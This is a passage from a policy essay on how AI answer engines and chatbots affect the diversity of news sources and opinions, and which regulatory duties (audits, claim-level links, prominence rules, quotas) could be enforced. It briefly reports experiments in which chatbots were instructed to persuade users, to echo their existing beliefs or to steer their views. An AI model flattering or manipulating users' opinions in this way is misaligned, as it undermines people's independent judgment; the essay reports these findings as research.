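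One plausible reason is that people type keywords into a search engine but ask a chatbot full questions, which often contain an opinion. "Rent control effects" is neutral, while "why does rent control make housing shortages worse?" invites a one-sided answer. If tenants and landlords each get answers that support their own position, opinions within each group become more alike while the public as a whole becomes more divided.

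Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiments with current answer engines, but Luettgau and colleagues tested a related danger. In their second study, with 1,711 people, they told some versions of GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed and others to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed beliefs more than the ordinary one did. In their first study, chatbot users were also no more likely than search users to switch sides on an issue. Participants researched assigned subjects and had little reason to defend their opinions, so people who look things up to win an argument may still behave as Sharma and colleagues found. There is therefore some evidence for self-made echo chambers, but not much.

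AI summaries can shift opinions even without a conversation. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favorable, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favorable. Each difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but notable for one short text.

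The summaries changed attitudes more when they were at the top of the page, where Google usually puts them. Summaries about benefits most influenced people who knew little about the issue and people who trusted AI. The summaries affected support for policies less consistently, and only those about harms clearly changed it.

If this experiment's effect carried over to housing, one dominant engine that stressed the harms of rent control would move most of its users in the same direction, while two engines of equal size that stressed opposite sides would pull their users 0.77 points apart. However, the researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided and measured opinions right after people read them. A real AI Overview often mentions both sides, and nobody knows how much of the effect would last a week.

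Conversations can have larger effects. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that in experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland, chatbots changed preferences by 10 percentage points in some cases. But the researchers had told those chatbots to persuade people. When Luettgau and colleagues let people research issues with ordinary chatbots, their views moved in a progressive direction by as much as the views of people using a search engine. The shift apparently came from the information people found, or from taking part in the study, rather than from anything particular to AI.

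*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the most direct test of convergence. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on policy proposals, such as tax reforms and targets for cutting emissions, before and after they talked to one of six chatbots. A control group talked to a chatbot about travel instead. The researchers compared the results with earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts.

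The chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The researchers found no reliable difference in how GPT-5, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek changed people's views, so a person who distrusts one company's chatbot and switches to another may be influenced in much the same way.

Yet people's opinions did not become more alike. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not clearly larger than in the control group, so chatbots may have had no effect on the spread. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also did not change significantly after the chatbot conversations, but it had shrunk by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls.

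This result counts against the expectation that AI will automatically bring people together. Under the rule in John Burn-Murdoch's simulation, the spread would have fallen by 20% if everyone had heard the same reply. In real conversations, the chatbots may have adapted to each person, or people may have picked out the arguments they liked. Participants in a deliberative poll, by contrast, have to listen to neighbors who disagree with them.

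The result counts equally against the fear that chatbots will erase disagreement. But the conversations lasted about ten minutes, so the result cannot rule out a slow effect over years. Most people also read AI Overviews rather than discuss tax reform with a chatbot, and short summaries vary less between readers than conversations do.

A company could design a chatbot to reduce disagreement. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment in which Walter instructed a version of GPT-4o to encourage more moderate views on American support for Ukraine. Some participants' views became more moderate, and part of the effect lasted a month. But the chatbot did little to reduce people's dislike of the other side.

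### A model of knowledge collapse

All these experiments lasted weeks at most. The main theory about the long run is a mathematical model that the political scientist Andrew Peterson set out in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). It concerns what a society knows, rather than how its members vote, and works in four steps.

1. Knowledge has a center and tails. Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with widely held ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges.
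2. People choose how to search. A full search draws on the whole curve. An AI search costs less but draws only on the middle. People can also decide not to search.
3. What they find enters a public stock of knowledge. The stock depends on recent finds, so an idea that nobody has looked up for a long time fades from it.
4. People decide what to do next by looking at how well each kind of search has paid off. A find is worth more if it brings the public stock closer to the truth.

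In Peterson's simulation of the model, making AI searches 20% cheaper than full ones left the public stock of knowledge 2.3 times as far from the truth as when both cost the same.

A made-up example shows how sensible choices can have this result. Suppose a full search about rent control takes 10 units of effort and gives the searcher 11 units of benefit, while an AI search takes 8 and gives 10. The net benefit is 1 for the full search and 2 for the AI search, so most people choose AI. Suppose also that one full search in ten turns up something unusual, such as a small town whose rent law worked differently from the rest. If 100 people do full searches, they add ten unusual findings to the public stock of knowledge, but they add only two if 80 of them switch to AI.

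The loss can correct itself because unusual findings become more valuable as they become scarce, perhaps to a researcher or journalist who wants something new to say. If the value of a full search rises from 11 to 13, its net gain is 3, and it is again a better choice than the AI search. In Peterson's model, the damage is smaller when people notice such changes quickly. Collapse happens because they judge the value of rare knowledge by past experience and react too slowly.

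The assumption that AI searches save time is the easiest to support. Luettgau and colleagues measured a saving of 6–10%, and the experiments that Aral and colleagues describe found a saving of about half. The 20% saving that Peterson assumes lies between these figures.

It is less certain that AI searches replace full ones. On Google they partly do, since people open fewer pages when an overview appears, a drop of 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's revised figures. Citations inside overviews did not make up for this drop, as they produced only about 8% of all clicks. At The Washington Post, however, readers searched more and opened slightly more articles when AI answers appeared. The model does not account for AI searches that lead to full ones.

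The weakest assumption is that AI returns only the center. It fits chatbots that answer from their training alone, such as the models that stopped mentioning certain climate policies after post-training. An answer engine also retrieves pages, which can be obscure. The Post's AI answers drew on less popular topics than the articles that readers without AI chose to open. This is the opposite of what Peterson's second step would predict, although a less popular topic is not the same as a rare idea.

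There is hardly any evidence on whether people notice what they are missing. Agarwal and Sen's participants were equally satisfied with and without overviews. This may be because they lost nothing of value, or because they could not miss an argument they had never seen. Peterson's model shows how much depends on which explanation is true, but it cannot determine which one is.

No one has measured whether the public stock of knowledge is shrinking. The closest evidence concerns writing. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) reviewed research on language, perspective and reasoning. They describe a loop in which models favor common words and ideas, people adopt them, and the resulting text makes them even more common. Some of their best evidence is a decline in the variety of writing styles on Reddit and in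 scientific papers. They also cite research in which AI-written college essays varied less than students' own and resembled those of affluent applicants.

The evidence that AI makes people think alike is weaker than the evidence that it makes them write alike. Much of the research on perspective compares what models write with what people say in surveys, and finds that the models reproduce mainstream opinions and miss the variety within groups. These findings do not show that using the models changes people's opinions. Sourati and colleagues argue that repeated use will pass this narrowness on to people, but most of the studies they cite do not follow people's beliefs over time. Even the change in writing has a simpler explanation, since machines now write part of the text. A tenant who asks ChatGPT to polish a letter to the city council may send one that reads like everyone else's and still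 hold an unusual opinion about rent control.

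## Which diversity duties could work

The evidence that AI answers make people think alike is weak, but a few outlets receive a large share of the news citations. Lawmakers who want to act on this could require Google to disclose more about its answers, improve the links in them, choose sources differently or change what the text says. Compliance is harder to check the more a duty controls the content of the answer.

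### A legal category for AI search

The most complete proposal comes from Oster and Busch, the law professors who advised Germany's media authorities. They place answer engines between platforms and content providers, because an answer engine publishes its own text, as a newspaper does, but only software controls what the text says. They want the German states to create a category for this in the State Media Treaty, perhaps called "AI service", with at least these rules:

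- General law applies to providers, for what goes into their systems as well as what comes out.
- Providers are responsible for the text they generate and must design their systems so that answers comply with the law.
- They must take all technically possible and necessary measures against invented claims, systematic distortion, suppression of data and systematic discrimination against social groups. Each provider chooses its own methods.
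- They must name and link their sources, and may not sell this as an extra.
- They must appoint a representative in Germany who can receive legal documents.
- They must disclose how they train their models, in the way that search engines disclose their selection criteria.
- They may not discriminate against journalistic content when they generate answers.
- They must make especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find.
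- They must at least tell users when an answer is tailored to their presumed interests. Further rules should protect diversity against targeting.
- Existing rules can still apply alongside the new ones, for example when part of an answer is clearly somebody else's content.

The states would have to justify all this as protection of pluralism, because the EU treaties leave that field to the member states. The EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure about training, but for product safety. Oster and Busch also want the EU to clarify whether the Digital Services Act covers AI search, and expect the next opportunity in 2027, when that law is due for review.

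They are less clear about liability. They write that giving providers the same protection as hosting services would be just as natural, since no human checks the text, but their list makes providers fully responsible. The list also contains no duty to present several views. The rule against distortion comes closest, since an engine that always left out the tenants' arguments on rent control might break it, but a court would first have to decide what counts as an undistorted answer.

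*From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, puts competition law first because it is the fastest way for authorities to impose binding rules on Google. It proposes fair ranking, clear attribution, publishers' control over their content and possibly payment for it, followed by labels and public funding for journalism. Britain has since imposed the first three. The brief also recommends that regulators define success as more visits to publishers, more varied outlets, fewer errors and better plurality scores, but it sets no targets. These goals can conflict. If Google sent many more readers to the BBC, visits to publishers would rise, but the diversity of what people read might fall.

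### Labels, published criteria and audits

Interface proposes "nutrition labels" that explain in a standard form how a system produced its answer and what kinds of sources it used. A label on an answer about rent control might list two national newspapers, one lobby group and no academic research. An auditor could compare the label with the links in the answer, but not with what the model learned in training.

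Labels may also inspire too much confidence. Interface suggests that a label showing public service media would guarantee a trustworthy result, yet it cites research from October 2025 in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. A summary can be wrong even if its source is excellent. Aral and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when it has links, even incorrect ones, which suggests that labels could have the same effect.

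In Britain, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) already legally obliges Google to publish an explanation of how it selects and ranks content, including in AI features. Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. It may withhold details that would help people manipulate the results. That exception is sensible, since one man's AI-built site has already appeared in many chatbot answers about an election. But it will probably leave the published criteria too general for anyone to test a particular answer against them.

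Regular statistics would be more useful. Aral and colleagues want governments to require audited reports from the dominant answer engines, showing by topic how often AI answers appear, what kinds of sites they cite, how often people click and how many claims lack support. They also ask the companies for similar figures every quarter. Quarterly figures would have shown the jump in AI answers about Covid within months and narrowed down when it happened.

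They also want governments to fund universities and civil society groups to repeat the measurements at intervals. Their model is the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. The sample would need to be much larger than IPPR's sample for British news, in which the BBC appeared in 52.5% of 61 AI Overviews. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 12.5 percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take roughly 1,060 answers, and more if many of the questions concerned the same few stories.

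A company that knows the audit questions could improve its answers to those and neglect the rest. Auditors could keep some questions secret and replace others each year, as statisticians update the inflation basket. They would use the questions that stay the same to measure change over time, and the secret ones to check whether the company had improved only the answers it expected them to test.

Britain considered an independent audit of Google's systems at the outset but decided against it. Publishers supported the audit, while Google called it inefficient and disproportionate. The CMA will instead review Google's own reports, every six months in the first year and then annually if it is satisfied. It can still commission an outside expert if it becomes concerned.

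### A link for every claim

Suppose a city council rejects rent control by eight votes to seven, and a reader asks an answer engine what happened. The engine replies in four sentences, giving the result, the mayor's argument that a cap would stop construction, the tenants' union's reaction and the date of the next debate. Links to the public broadcaster, a national newspaper and a news agency appear below the text. The broadcaster and the newspaper have rewritten the agency's report.

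Aral and colleagues ask companies to link every nontrivial claim to the passage that supports it. In this example, the reader could see that the mayor's argument came from the agency's report, and might notice the same wording in the other two articles. Oster and Busch's duty to name and link sources is less specific, but it is also meant to let readers check an answer.

Researchers already know how to check compliance, because Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the cited pages claim by claim. A regulator could reasonably treat a claim that conflicts with the page it cites as a breach. If researchers found no support for a claim, they may have missed part of the page, so a regulator would need the company's own copy of the page before imposing a fine.

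The duty could also make answers more cautious. A company that had to link every claim might leave out a useful sentence such as "Most economists doubt that rent control increases supply, but few have studied this city," because no single passage supports it. The company might instead string together statements copied from individual pages.

For public health, civic information and emergencies, Aral and colleagues also want a "link-out floor", a minimum number of diverse links that readers can see without scrolling. Anyone could check compliance by counting the links. They also propose a fast appeal for cases where an engine systematically overlooks authoritative sources. But so few readers click on links inside an AI Overview that a fourth or fifth link would probably affect how diverse the answer looks more than what people read.

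The CMA faces a similar problem with its attribution rule. It may judge the rule by how many links appear and how often, or by whether users trust the answers. These measures would not show whether the links all led to the same few publishers.

### Equal treatment and trusted outlets

Oster and Busch's proposed ban on discrimination would extend the existing rule for search engines to the writing of AI answers. The British rule already applies to AI features, so it bars Google from favoring a newspaper for buying advertising or having a commercial agreement with Google.

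Unequal citation counts cannot prove a breach, since one newspaper may have covered the story better. A more reliable test could be modeled on housing discrimination research, in which two equally qualified applicants of different backgrounds apply for the same apartment. An auditor would give the engine the same article under two publishers' names and see which version it cited. Only the company can run this test properly, because outsiders do not control which pages the engine retrieves.

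The CMA relies on Google's reports and publishers' complaints instead. Google must notify the CMA when at least 50 publishers give feedback about the same significant change within 30 business days. A change that hurt 20 local newspapers in one region might never trigger a notification. When the CMA consulted on the rule, nobody proposed a specific way to measure whether it was working.

Equal treatment may also leave concentration unchanged. An engine that applies the same relevance test to every outlet complies with the rule, even if a large newspaper passes the test most often and the engine cites that newspaper in every answer.

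Prominence rules deliberately favor selected outlets by making them easier to find. *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“* (Busch and Oster, 2026) suggests that the EU should make trustworthy providers more visible online. Its examples are public authorities, public broadcasters, other quality journalism and recognized research institutions. Including public authorities is awkward because Germany's media authorities objected in 2021 when Google gave priority to a ministry's health portal.

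The British government proposed something similar for social media in June 2026. It wants platforms to give prominence to news from public service broadcasters, and perhaps from national and local publishers too. *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that ministers planned to ask the platforms to act voluntarily and to legislate if they refused. The government had not decided how to define a trustworthy publisher. *Prominence for news online* (Enders Analysis, 2026) calls defining quality news "extremely difficult" and designating the providers almost as hard.

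A prominence rule is easy to check, since an auditor only has to look for a designated outlet and note its position. But it can increase concentration. Take the invented engine with eight outlets, used earlier to explain the measures. Suppose a rule adds 25 citations for every 100 the engine already gives:

| Who gets the extra citations | Largest outlet's share | HHI | Effective number of outlets |
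|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 2,300 | 4.3 |
| The largest outlet | 52% | 3,152 | 3.2 |
| The four smallest, equally | 32% | 1,732 | 5.8 |

The effect therefore depends on who is on the list and, in Britain, would also depend on the engine. The BBC is already the most cited news source in AI Overviews, so a rule that favored it would probably increase concentration there. ChatGPT cited the BBC in none of IPPR's tests, so the same rule could add a missing source if the BBC let OpenAI use its articles.

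### Prominence and must-carry rules in broadcasting

British law guarantees public service broadcasters the first five channels on the television program guide. In return, they have obligations such as making news and a minimum amount of original programming. The arrangement is simple to enforce, but viewers can bypass the guide. The UK government's *Watch this space* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of people who look first to live television for something to watch fell from 41% to 33% between 2020 and 2025, while the share for on-demand services rose from 43% to 56% and for YouTube from 8% to 14%. A law passed in 2024 extends prominence to broadcasters' apps on smart TVs, but Interface notes that the law does not cover AI answers.

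The UK government also reports that people who get news from public service media are better informed and less polarized. This does not show that prominence caused the difference, because well-informed people may already prefer such news.

Germany already chooses outlets for smart TVs, where public broadcasters and certain private channels must be easy to find. The media authorities select the private channels using criteria such as how much news and regional coverage each channel broadcasts and how much of its program it produces itself. These criteria avoid judging opinions, but they favor organizations with money for staff and production.

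Must-carry rules require a distributor to include certain channels, wherever it places them. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the American rule that cable companies must carry local television stations. The rule turned out to be a small burden. According to figures in the Court's opinion, 94.5% of cable systems did not have to drop any channels, mostly because they had unused capacity.

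The must-carry rule preserved broadcast stations but guaranteed nothing about their content. In 1993 the FCC decided that stations devoted mainly to home shopping also qualified, so a cable company could meet part of its duty by carrying them.

Must-carry rules are a better model for the links in an AI answer than for its text. Cable companies could check their compliance by reading a list of channels, and a viewer who found a protected channel got all of it. Neither is true of an AI answer. If a rule puts the public broadcaster's link first, the reader may still see one sentence based on its report, in the engine's words. A short answer also has no spare room, so each source a rule adds to the text tends to push something else out.

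### Source quotas and disputed claims

Aral and colleagues ask companies to adopt diversity quotas for reliable sources, with goals for each topic, so that engines rely less on "a small set of 'usual suspects'". They do not propose making the quotas law, and they do not specify how many sources an answer should have or who would decide which sources are reliable.

An engine could meet a source quota without changing its answer. If a rule required six outlets for the council vote question, the engine could keep its three links and add three regional newspapers that had printed the same agency report. With equal shares, the HHI of the citations would fall from 3,333 to 1,667 and the effective number of outlets would rise from three to six, but all four sentences of the answer would still come from that one report. A neighborhood news site that had interviewed the council member with the deciding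 vote might be cited only for the date, or not at all.

One remedy is to count only sources that contributed to the answer, though this would revive the "significant contribution" test that the CMA dropped from its attribution rule. Google had warned that the test might force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. Testing contribution by removing each source in turn and regenerating the answer would take many repetitions, because answers vary from run to run even when the sources stay the same.

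A stricter quota might count a source only if it supports a claim in the answer that no other cited source supports. The three regional newspapers would fail this test, while the neighborhood site would pass if the answer used its interview. Outside auditors could approximate the test with the methods they already use to match claims to pages. However, an engine might add trivia, such as how long the meeting lasted, to make a source count.

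Aral and colleagues also want engines to mark claims on which reputable sources disagree and to highlight how confident the system is. They cite research in which such signals reduced overreliance on AI without slowing people down. The participants in that research were comparing cars, though, so the information they needed was either right or wrong, unlike an answer about whether rent control is fair.

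Readers would learn more from seeing the mayor's claim that a cap would stop construction marked as disputed than from a fourth link. To check such marks, an auditor would need a set of claims that experts had already sorted into disputed and settled, and would then count the disputed claims left unmarked and the settled claims marked as disputed. This is feasible for medicine or economics but harder for last night's news.

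Marks create two opposite risks. An industry group could get an inconvenient finding marked by publishing a respectable-looking objection. Readers might also assume that every unmarked claim is settled. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in experiments with news headlines. Putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had none.

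### Duties to present several views

Busch and Oster go further in their recommendations for media intermediaries in general, suggesting a duty to ensure that users see minority and opposing opinions as well as content that matches their own views. They did not design this duty for AI answers and left it out of their list for the new AI category, which may have been wise.

A duty to show people opinions opposite to their own makes sense for a social media feed that keeps showing landlords other landlords' posts. But a company has to know or guess a person's opinion before it can comply, so the rule could give companies a legal reason to profile their users' politics. For AI answers, it would be safer to require the same range of views for everyone.

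Somebody would then have to list the views to measure coverage against. A public debate sometimes supplies that list. The transcript of the council meeting would show which arguments the members made, and an auditor could count how many appeared in the answer. If the members made six arguments and the answer included only one, the mayor's, its coverage would be 17%. No regulator would have to decide which arguments deserved a place. The list would still leave out the views of people with no representative on the council, such as tenants who had already moved away, and it would count a foolish argument the same as a good one.

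For most questions there is no such transcript, and a regulator that set a pass mark would face the problems of false balance and political pressure described earlier. It could instead publish coverage scores for a range of questions without fining anyone. Newspapers and rival companies could then point out that an engine kept omitting one side, and the engine's owner could defend the omission. Publishing scores would still influence what companies write, but far less than a legal duty with penalties.

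### Choosing an engine or a set of sources

Structural measures try to give people more than one answer to choose from, without changing the text of the answers. SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK* describes a proposal to require Android phones and the Chrome browser to show screens that ask people to choose a search engine. The CMA has already made Google's voluntary tool for transferring a user's search data a legal requirement.

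A choice screen probably changes little by itself. In a field experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), requiring Google users to make an active choice of search engine raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. In the earlier example, where one of three engines has 90% of use, moving 1.1 points from it to the other two would raise the effective number of sources in the whole system from 5.3 to 5.5. Experience with a rival engine seems to matter more. When the researchers paid users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it.

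People could also choose the sources. Interface suggests that labels could let users decide what types of sources their answers draw on. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, started a chat service in June 2026 that uses a database of 12,000 publishers it considers reliable, according to *How Can You Trust the News?* (Battelle, 2026). Such a service shifts the choice of sources to another company, which is useful if people can choose among several. An auditor can easily check that the service stays within its list. People may, however, choose lists that agree with them, as many did when they picked links from Google's results.

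New engines also need pages to search. KGI complained that the first British proposals would not create syndication, in which Google supplies search results that rivals can build on. Syndication lowers the cost of starting a competitor, but it spreads Google's choice of pages to every engine that uses its results.

An independent index would avoid this. In 2019, Dirk Lewandowski, who later wrote the first report for the German media authorities, argued that Europe should pay for an open index of the web and let others build search engines on it. The EU has since funded a research project, OpenWebSearch.eu, to develop one. A public index would keep the state away from the wording of answers, although whoever ran it would still decide which sites to collect and how often.

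Europe's record with public search engines is discouraging. France and Germany announced a joint project called Quaero in 2005. Germany left within two years, and the project produced research but no rival to Google. An index also needs constant updating to be useful for news, so a single grant would not be enough.

Interface also recommends spending public money on journalism, citing Denmark's subsidies for private news organizations and suggesting a tax on large online platforms. It notes that the European Commission has proposed €3.2 billion for its media program in the next long-term EU budget. Subsidies could keep the neighborhood news site running, so its interview would be there for an engine to find. An auditor can easily track the money, but governments could use it to reward friendly coverage unless an independent body distributed it.

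### What regulators could enforce now

Regulators could already enforce duties that require companies to report how often AI answers appear and which outlets they cite, link claims to their sources, and display a minimum number of links. Outsiders can check compliance with a large enough sample, without judging which opinions deserve space. Prominence rules and simple quotas are just as easy to check, but companies can comply with both without making readers better off.

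Bans on discrimination, and any quota that counts only sources that shaped the text, require tests that only the company can run. The Digital Services Act and the British rules let authorities demand information from Google, so they could require such tests and have independent experts supervise them. Measures of coverage and marks on disputed claims are ready to be used in published comparisons, but not as a basis for fines.

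Claim-level links and independent audits are therefore the best duties to start with, even though neither would by itself make an answer more diverse. If the audits showed that citations were becoming more concentrated, lawmakers would have better grounds for a quota and some idea of how large it should be.
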